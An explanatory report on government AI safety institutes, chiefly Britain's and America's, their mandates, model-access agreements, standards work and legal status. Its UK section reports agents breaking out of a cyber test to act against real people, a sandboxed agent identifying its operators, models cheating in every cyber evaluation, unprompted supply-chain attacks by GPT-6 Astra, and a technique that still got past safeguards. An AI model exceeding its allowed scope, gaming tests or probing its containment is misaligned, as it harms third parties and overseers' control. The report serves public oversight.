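# Government AI safety institutes: their mandates, voluntary best practices and standards bodies

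## What AI safety institutes are and how technical standards are made

An AI safety institute is a technical body, run or funded by a government, that studies and tests advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year seven jurisdictions had one or a similar body. Their official names differ. Singapore gave the task to its existing Digital Trust Centre, France has an AI Evaluation Center, and the British and American institutes have both changed their names since opening.

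Most AI safety institutes cannot order a company to do anything. They test the models that developers agree to show them, publish some of what they learn, and recommend ways of working. These recommendations start as voluntary best practice, which is published advice that nobody is legally required to follow. Some of this advice later becomes part of technical standards, and some standards become part of the law. Other organisations carry out both steps under their own rules, and the institutes do not control either step.

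### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the bodies that existed by autumn 2024 and identifies the British, American and Japanese institutes as a distinct type. All three are inside government. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Japanese one to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and the American one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency in the Commerce Department. They rely on technical staff and deal with the safety of the most advanced models, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. They have no regulatory powers, so they cannot fine a developer or block a release.

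Araujo and colleagues regard the lack of powers as a strength. They argue that an institute without powers can stay small, hire specialists and keep out of the political fights that surround a large industry. They also think government status helps with access to models, because a company that turns down a voluntary request may later face a stricter law, and because other agencies can share sensitive information with an institute that they would keep from a private tester. These are judgements rather than measurements, because the oldest institute was eleven months old when they wrote.

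The European Union's AI Office fits the description of an AI safety institute poorly. It has an AI safety unit and represents the EU at meetings of institutes, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, denied that the Office was an institute. It was the only one in the group with regulatory powers. Institutes elsewhere, the think tank wrote, would "only guide regulation, not make it". The Office also had the broadest remit and had grown out of an existing structure, while most of the others were new. More than three months after its launch, it had still not hired a head for its safety unit.

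Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the first institutes into research, standards and cooperation. All three involve evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. For instance, an evaluation might test whether a model can help a user attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Research improves these tests and the science behind them. Cooperation means sharing methods and results with companies, academics and other governments.

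Work on standards includes both *developing* a standard, which means finding out what good practice is and writing it down so that others can repeat it, and *setting* it, which means having a recognised organisation adopt the text. The first institutes did a good deal of work on developing standards but almost none on setting them.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The model for AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate public effort on the most capable AI models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on the 1st and 2nd. The American institute dates from the same month.

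The participating governments, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which explains the institutes' focus. It identifies particular risks at the "frontier", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, along with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. The dangers it names are deliberate misuse and loss of control, with special concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. The participants also commissioned a scientific report on these risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

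Japan set up its institute in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network. China did not join. A number of AI companies also made safety commitments at the summit. Within six months, other governments were copying the British institute, before anyone could know how well it worked.

### Testing, standard-setting, enforcement and certification

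An *AI safety institute* can test a developer's new model before release, if the developer agrees, and report what it found. The members of a *standards body* agree on a method for carrying out such tests or managing the risks, and publish it for anyone to use. They have no contact with the model itself. A *regulator* can demand documents from the developer and penalize it for breaking the law. A *certifier*, usually a private audit firm, compares the developer's practice with a published standard and grants or withholds a certificate.

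| Role | What it produces | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | Test results and advice | The developer decides what to do |
| Standards body | A published method or set of requirements | Nothing, since it judges no company |
| Regulator | Decisions under a statute | An order or a fine |
| Certifier | A certificate of conformity | No certificate, and perhaps lost customers |

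In practice, these roles overlap. The EU AI Office both tests and enforces. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but NIST's guidance on AI is advice that it publishes itself, and no international body has voted on it. ISO, the best-known standards body, does not certify anyone. Auditors issue ISO certificates, which show that a company follows a procedure, but not that a government has tested its model and found it safe.

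### How an international AI standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, known as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO dates the subcommittee to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as its secretariat. The engineers' association IEEE, the International Telecommunication Union and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC also write AI standards. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) judged SC 42 the most active and best established of the international bodies. In August 2024 she counted 39 participating members, 26 observers, 31 published standards and 35 in preparation.

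Some standards define terms, some describe how an organisation should manage a process, some specify how to measure or test a product, and some make systems work together. According to Fort, committees had put most of their effort into terminology by 2024 and were moving on to risk management. Work on measurement and testing, where institutes have the most to offer, lagged behind.

The procedure stands in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year as the first single rulebook for both organisations. A national body may propose a new standard. So may the subcommittee's own secretariat, another committee, the management boards and their advisory groups, the chief executives, and certain outside organisations with "category A" liaison status. The proposal then passes through these stages:

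| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or early draft | A formal proposal within 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | A 12-week ballot: two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five members in a committee the size of SC 42 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in a working group of experts |
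| Committee | Committee draft | Normally eight weeks for comments, then consensus in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | A 12-week ballot of all national bodies: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | A last ballot, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical change |
| Publication | International Standard | |

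ISO's guide for delegates, which predates the current rulebook, gives two months for the last ballot (ISO, 2020). Abstentions and votes against without stated reasons do not count at the proposal and enquiry stages. Consensus is defined as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair has to hear objectors and try to satisfy them, but objectors have no veto.

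At their default lengths, the first ballot, the comment period and the enquiry ballot take 32 weeks in total, not counting the time needed for drafting and answering comments. Committees plan for a standard to take three years. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the approval stage after 36, though it can grant one extension of up to a year. To save time, a committee can skip the committee stage or publish its working draft as a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full standard. Fort gives five years as the typical interval between revisions, although a committee may start one earlier.

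### Where an institute can enter

Each country has one vote in SC 42, which its national standards body casts (ANSI for the United States, the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom). An institute has no seat of its own, but Fort describes two ways it can take part. It can advise the national body on how to vote and what to propose, or the national body can nominate someone from the institute as an expert in a working group. The nomination is probably more useful than it sounds, since working groups write the drafts on which everyone else comments. The nominated expert should argue technical points and leave national interests aside.

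The alternative is liaison status, which ISO/IEC grant to organisations that are not national bodies. Liaisons cannot vote, but those in category A can attend meetings, comment, propose new standards and send experts who may lead a project. A category A liaison must be a non-profit legal entity with members, and its membership must be open worldwide or across a broad region. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that wish to follow the work. Category C admits an organisation to a single working group, and the organisation should still be multinational in its aims and its standards work.

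A unit inside one country's ministry does not meet these conditions, but an association of institutes might if it became a legal entity with members and a way of reaching decisions. ISO's current list of SC 42 liaisons includes no AI safety institute. It does include the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, the industry consortium MLCommons and, in category C, the European Parliament and a trade body for testing and certification firms. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which has liaison status, but the EU has no vote because it is not a country.

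### How voluntary text gains legal force

A standard binds nobody when it first appears. Four routes can change that, and they do not all require the same kind of document.

Standards can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation, as Fort notes. A legislature may require companies to follow a named standard, or may offer lighter treatment to those that do. If the law cites a dated edition, the requirements stay the same even as the technology changes, whereas citing the current edition lets the standards committee change them without a vote in parliament.

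The European method is **presumption of conformity**. The statute sets out a duty in general terms, and a *harmonised standard*, written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, supplies the detail. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method is good enough. Because this is expensive and uncertain, most firms prefer to rely on the presumption.

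**Procurement terms.** A buyer can write a standard into a contract, which obliges the seller to comply with it. Governments are large buyers and can often change their purchasing terms without new legislation. But the clause binds only companies that choose to sell to that buyer, and it usually covers only the product being sold.

**Evidence of reasonable care.** Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would. A published standard helps a court decide how much care that is, but neither compliance nor noncompliance settles the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though the trade had no general custom of carrying one.

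Presumption of conformity depends on formal adoption by a European standards body, but a contract can name any document that both sides accept, and a court can consider any published practice it finds relevant. Guidance from an institute could therefore acquire legal weight in a lawsuit or a purchase without going through SC 42. A legislature may cite any document in a statute, but it has good reason to prefer one that many countries have agreed on.

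### The charge of duplication

Araujo and colleagues report an early concern that AI safety institutes would duplicate the work of ISO and other standards bodies, which already had the procedures, members and recognition to do it, and that it would be unclear who was responsible. Institutes might also duplicate one another's work, because most of them run general evaluations that have little to do with their own country.

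The usual reply is, first, that a process planned to take three years, with revisions every five, cannot keep up with models that change within months. Second, Fort points out that the members of SC 42 are mostly general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI, which collect the views of interested parties in their own countries. Industry can easily dominate such a process, and an institute could advise the national body on behalf of the public. Third, a committee has no unreleased model on which to try out a proposed test, while the British and American institutes have had some access to such models.

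Fort rated several arrangements for responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Standards written jointly by the institutes of the countries that signed at Seoul scored high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, because a group of mostly rich countries would be writing rules for everyone. SC 42 scored high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. A track between the United States and China scored high on expertise and in the middle on the other two. Fort proposed that like-minded institutes draft standards and then submit them to SC 42, but acknowledged that most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for international rules, reports the same trade-off between speed and legitimacy. The ratings are Fort's own estimates, and she also co-wrote the survey with Araujo and Guest,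 so its agreement with her paper adds little support.

On balance, the reply seems right about drafting and testing, where the institutes had something to contribute, but it is a weaker argument that they should adopt standards themselves.

The reply also makes it harder to answer another early criticism, that institutes depend on the firms they test. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, observed that worries about regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, are especially awkward here because an institute needs good relations with AI companies to see their models. Companies can therefore withdraw the access that sets an institute apart from a standards committee. Araujo and colleagues add that a comfortable voluntary arrangement may weaken support for regulation. They suggest that institutes be open about their work and leave enforcement to other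 agencies, though they also see a case for combining expertise and enforcement in one body, so that the people writing the rules understand the technology.

### Five questions for comparing institutes

Institutes with similar names can differ in almost everything that matters. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. **What is the legal basis?** A statute is harder to undo than a minister's decision. Money matters as well: in 2024 the British institute had funding in view until 2030, while the American one depended on a yearly allocation from Congress.

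2. **What access does the institute get, and on what terms?** Variengien and Martinet, in *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), warned that thorough evaluation may need more than an API, the interface through which customers send a model requests. It makes a difference whether testers see only the model's answers or also its inner workings, and whether they get a version from before the developer trained it to behave.

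3. **What did the institute find, and did developers change anything?** A test that alters nothing may still inform a government, but it has not made the model safer. The findings also have limits. Critics whom Araujo and colleagues cite argued that developers can game benchmarks, and that a model tested in isolation reveals little about its effects in use.

4. **What reached a standards body?** Publishing a guide is easy to count and proves little. Better evidence would be a proposal on the committee's list, an expert in a working group or wording that survives into the final standard.

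5. **What happens if a company refuses?** By 2024 journalists had already reported that companies were not giving the British institute the cooperation it sought, which the institute denied. Where access is voluntary, a refusal may cost a company some goodwill. The EU AI Office can request information from the developer under the AI Act and apply sanctions.

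## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Ministers set up the British institute by announcement in November 2023, without a statute. They have since renamed it, narrowed its focus and moved it to another department, also without legislation. It still became the best-funded body of its kind, and the large American developers have usually let it test their models before release.

### Origins and place in government

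The institute grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million and was chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who still chairs the institute. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it wanted to keep rapid advances in AI from taking Britain and the rest of the world by surprise. The staff were to test advanced models, do basic research on safety and pass on what they learned.

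The institute was a directorate of DSIT, so it was a group of civil servants under a minister, with no legal existence of its own. A prime minister can therefore move it quickly. Andy Burnham did so in July 2026, when he took office, abolished DSIT and divided up its work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, the institute goes to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This brings it closer to the centre of power, but Hogarth warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The institute is at greater risk of losing staff than most directorates, because the companies it tests also want to hire them.

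In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on behalf of a Commons committee to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of another Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said in a statement, quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI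 institute*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle nevertheless insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, objected that the government had promised to address a range of harms through the institute and now had no clear plan to address them elsewhere. The institute also gained a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*.

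Later publications suggest that Kyle was mostly right about the research and Birtwistle was right about the omission. The AI Security Institute has since published studies of chatbots that answer voters' questions, models that flatter their users, and AI's effect on office productivity, none of which is strictly a security subject. It has also continued to study whether models behave as their developers intend and whether people can control them if they do not. Its subjects do not include discrimination by AI systems.

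### Budget and staff

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at $10 million a year.

The institute's funding is fairly secure for a body with no statutory basis. DSIT set aside £240 million for the four financial years to 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, equal to half that settlement. The purposes listed in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include developing technical standards as well as testing. Ministers made a separate National Agentic Security Unit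 responsible for responding to AI agents that go out of control, and Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* reports £40 million for that unit.

### Access by agreement

The institute has signed agreements with several developers, but the public knows more about their subjects than their terms. Anthropic signed a memorandum in February 2025. The UK government announced it together with the institute's new name and presented it as an agreement on using AI to help the economy grow. OpenAI signed a memorandum in July 2025. Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither specifies how long the institute may test a model before release or what happens if it finds something alarming. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share models, data and ideas for joint research. The institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and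 the resilience of society.

In practice, the institute's testers get more access than paying customers do. They have worked with models whose protective filters were turned off, so that they could measure the models' underlying abilities. In July 2026 the institute described tests of the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own models. Companies would not normally show these things to outsiders, and no British law requires them to do so.

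It is less clear who controls publication, because no published rule settles whether a developer may see a report in advance, ask for changes or stop it. The institute posts results for named models on its own site, and developers summarise outside tests in their system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. But developers decide which findings to put in front of customers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model omitted independent findings about unwanted behaviour that the system card described. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can compare the two documents.

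A Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused, because it considered refusal a breach of what they had agreed at Bletchley Park. Access had improved by 16 June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

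Three months later the institute lost access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the White House asked the companies to withhold them until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

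Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test the models that marked large jumps in capability.

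Formally, the American request set an order of testing and did not forbid British tests, but a company in a hurry may release a model as soon as the first reviewer has finished. The interruption was short. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The episode still showed how the British government responds when a company refuses, since it issued a reassuring statement and waited.

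### Tests of cyberattack capability

The institute's best-known results concern models' hacking ability, which it tests in two ways. The first is a set of 95 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, in four grades of difficulty. The second is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry an attack through many connected stages. The range is closer to a real intrusion because the model has to combine skills that the short tasks test separately, recover from mistakes and keep going.

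One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. In May a later saved version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

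Ten attempts provide poor evidence of which model is better or how much the newer version of Mythos Preview improved. If its two versions were equally capable, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time, by a standard exact test. There is stronger evidence that models could now finish the course at all. The AI Security Institute had tested seven models on two ranges in March, and GPT-5.5 in April was only the second model to complete a whole attack. Finishing a simulation does not show that a model could beat defenders who notice the intrusion and respond.

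The institute's own research gives two more reasons to be careful with such scores. Models do better when testers allow them more computing time, so a test with a low limit understates what a well-funded attacker could get from them. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber capability, by pursuing goals outside the task or breaking rules they had been given. Testers who miss the cheating will credit a model with a skill it did not use. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the institute's concern that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

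Within days of the institute's April finding on Mythos, ministers cited it in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April. They told business leaders to change how they respond to the threat, so the test was useful to the government whether or not it led to changes in the model.

The institute has also compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to measure how long restrictions on the closed ones might help. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If this holds, safeguards on a closed model give defenders less than a year before open-weight models match its cyber abilities.

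### The test runs of August 2026

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that, during one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 instances and named the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute was not aware of any real-world harm.

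According to OpenAI's own published account of the design, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text, a common exercise in computer security. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. But the testers had given them live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The limits of the exercise therefore depended partly on written instructions, which the agents could ignore.

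Of the 19 events, 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging whether one model is more dangerous than the other would require the number of runs each made, because one run can produce several events. The events show that a government laboratory with specialist staff could make much the same mistake as the companies, some of whose agents had broken out of tests that summer. The institute had some warning. In April it had published an experiment in which an agent inside one of its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures.

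The institute worked with the code-hosting company GitHub to remove what an agent had left behind and notify the affected users, SecurityBrief UK reported. It also tightened the rules for internet access, added monitoring that can stop an agent in real time, and began to redesign its tests so that containment would not depend on how the model behaved. On 1 October it reported on these changes and the remaining work, and on 23 October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

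### GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, this time from tests that were entirely simulated. The tests measured how often a model with a legitimate task carries out a supply-chain attack on a target outside that task without being asked. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

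This number is more informative than the 19 events of August because it has a denominator and a comparison. However, it describes a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off, so it is not the rate at which the released product attacks third parties. It measures the model's inclination to attack, which was between four and five times higher in the newer model. OpenAI still released Astra, and no British authority could have required the company to wait for the institute's findings or to publish them with the launch.

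### Repaired safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described changes they had made in response to the AI Security Institute's testing, and the institute published an account of its voluntary work with them. OpenAI had given the institute unreleased versions of its protections against biological misuse and information about how they worked. The institute's testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering repairs, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its filters. Anthropic let the institute attack early versions of the filters that guard its models against similar requests. One type of weakness was serious enough that Anthropic rebuilt part of the system instead of patching it.

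The best evidence that voluntary access makes models safer comes from companies that benefit from saying so, but the repairs they describe are specific and compatible with the institute's account. Testers probably could not have found as much without this access, because they needed to know which layer of protection had failed. In February 2026, after these repairs, the institute described an automated technique that still got past the best-defended systems.

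### Inspect

Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, may be the institute's most widely shared product. The institute released it as open source in spring 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a *solver* that gives the model each task and lets it use tools, and a *scorer* that grades the result. The scorer can compare the answer with a known solution or use another model to judge it. Because these parts are separate, a researcher can run the same test on a new model, or give the old model better tools, without rewriting the rest of the evaluation.

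In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests built with the British non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Later additions deal with agents, which act over many steps and leave long records. One toolkit isolates agents from other systems while they work, and another, Inspect Scout, helps people search the records for cheating or other odd behaviour. In 2026 the institute released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves money on expensive runs.

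METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, moved its measurements from its own software to Inspect. Laboratories can adopt a shared framework in this way without a committee. Those that do can exchange tests and repeat each other's results, which is much of the purpose of a measurement standard. They can still choose different tasks or limits, which can change a score considerably.

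### A government code becomes a European standard

The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is the clearest British example of voluntary advice turning into a formal standard. DSIT's cyber security policy staff, not the institute, wrote it with technical help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It covers protecting AI systems from attackers, such as someone who corrupts the training data or steals the model, but not assessing whether the model itself is dangerous.

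DSIT published a draft with 12 principles in May 2024 and took comments until August. It announced from the start that it meant to take the text to an international standards body. The final code appeared on 31 January 2025 with an implementation guide and a 13th principle, on the safe disposal of data and models at the end of their life. DSIT took the code to ETSI, a European standards body that companies and government departments can join directly. In April 2025, an ETSI committee on securing AI published it as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, which divides the 13 principles into 72 provisions that an organisation can check one by one.

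A Technical Specification needs only the approval of ETSI's own members. ETSI then put the text through the European Standard procedure, in which national standards organisations vote, and announced the resulting standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. National bodies must adopt a European Standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standard, so becoming one gave the British text much stronger standing.

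| Date | Text | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Draft code, 12 principles | DSIT, for comment |
| January 2025 | Final code, 13 principles | DSIT |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI committee |
| January 2026 | EN 304 223 | National standards organisations |

The whole process took about 20 months, compared with the three years that ISO committees plan for. DSIT had an easier task than the institute would have, because computer security is an old field and much of the code applies its established practices to a new kind of software. Nobody has comparable experience of deciding when a model is too capable to release. The standard remains voluntary, and it gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it.

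On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute set out which technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will develop them with industry, though none of these practices is yet a standard.

### The dispute over a statute

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Kyle spoke of turning the companies' voluntary agreements into law and making the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers, but neither happened. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards a bill under Burnham either.

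Members of Parliament have pressed harder for legislation since the summer's incidents. On 14 September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) called for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go further and ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or displacing human authorities. Its second reading is due on 13 November 2026, but such bills rarely become law and this one lacks government backing.

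The plan that most directly affects the institute comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to access models. It wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit releases. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

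The government has promised less. Narayan told Reuters in August that he would consider compulsory testing if it helped keep the public safe, but that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In October he announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to cover how serious AI incidents are reported and reviewed. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked, not on the company that made the system.

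The main argument against compelling companies to cooperate is that the institute would lose more than it gained. Araujo and colleagues argued along these lines when they counted its lack of powers as a strength. A law can require a company to hand over a finished model, but it is much harder to draft one that makes engineers explain how a filter works, lend an unfinished version or discuss a weakness before their lawyers have seen it. The repairs of 2025 depended on that kind of help. Companies also have reason to share as little as they can if they expect a tester's findings to be used in an enforcement case. Narayan's boast in August that British access to unreleased models was "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, is part of the same defence of the present arrangement.

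The committee's plan addresses much of this by separating the regulator from the institute. The separation would be incomplete, because the regulator would rely on the institute's evidence and the companies would know it. Still, financial regulators and air accident investigators operate despite similar tensions, and a company might cooperate more readily with a tester if the alternative were a formal demand from the regulator.

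The events of September 2026 weaken the case for relying on goodwill, since the institute lost access without having threatened anyone. They also show that the proposed remedy, a British statute, has a limit. It could forbid a company to sell a model in the United Kingdom until the institute had tested it, but it could not make an American company defy the White House. If neither government backed down, Britain would have to go without the model, and ministers have not said whether they would accept that.

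## The US centre at NIST: its mandates and its tests

The British institute's American counterpart is a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has had three names since November 2023 and no permanent director since July 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* of 8 November 2026. Five large American developers have agreed to let it test their models, in some cases with the safeguards removed, but the public sees very little of what it finds.

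### Three mandates compared

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required NIST to write guidelines for safe AI and develop ways of testing models, but did not explicitly create an institute. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute a few days later. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute continued to operate.

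NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarises the institute's original mandate. The second comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The third is on the web page of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood on 24 November 2026.

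| | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Risks to test for | Risks of advanced AI in general | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Same |
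| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American ones, and look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Standards | Write guidelines that speed up safe innovation | Help industry write voluntary standards, and ensure American dominance of international ones | Same, but working with "NIST staff" instead of a named laboratory |
| Foreign regulation | No separate task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology | Same |

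The centre's mandate changed in substance in June 2025. The centre kept its voluntary agreements, evaluations and work on guidelines, but lost the general task of addressing risks from advanced AI. It also gained two tasks that have little to do with safety: tracking how the United States compares with its rivals, and opposing other countries' regulation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called this a sharp departure from Biden's approach.

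The tests themselves changed less than that suggests. The institute was already testing for cyber and biological risks in 2024, and the 2025 list of risks begins with "such as", which leaves room for others. A risk that nobody has yet observed, for instance a model escaping human control, is hard to describe as "demonstrable", although the incidents of summer 2026 make it easier to argue that some forms of it now qualify. One of the centre's research posts deals with models that cheat on agent evaluations.

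Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the change by claiming that regulations and censorship had been presented as national security and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was wrong about the institute, which had never had the power to limit anyone and issued its guidelines as advice.

### "Super Intelligence"

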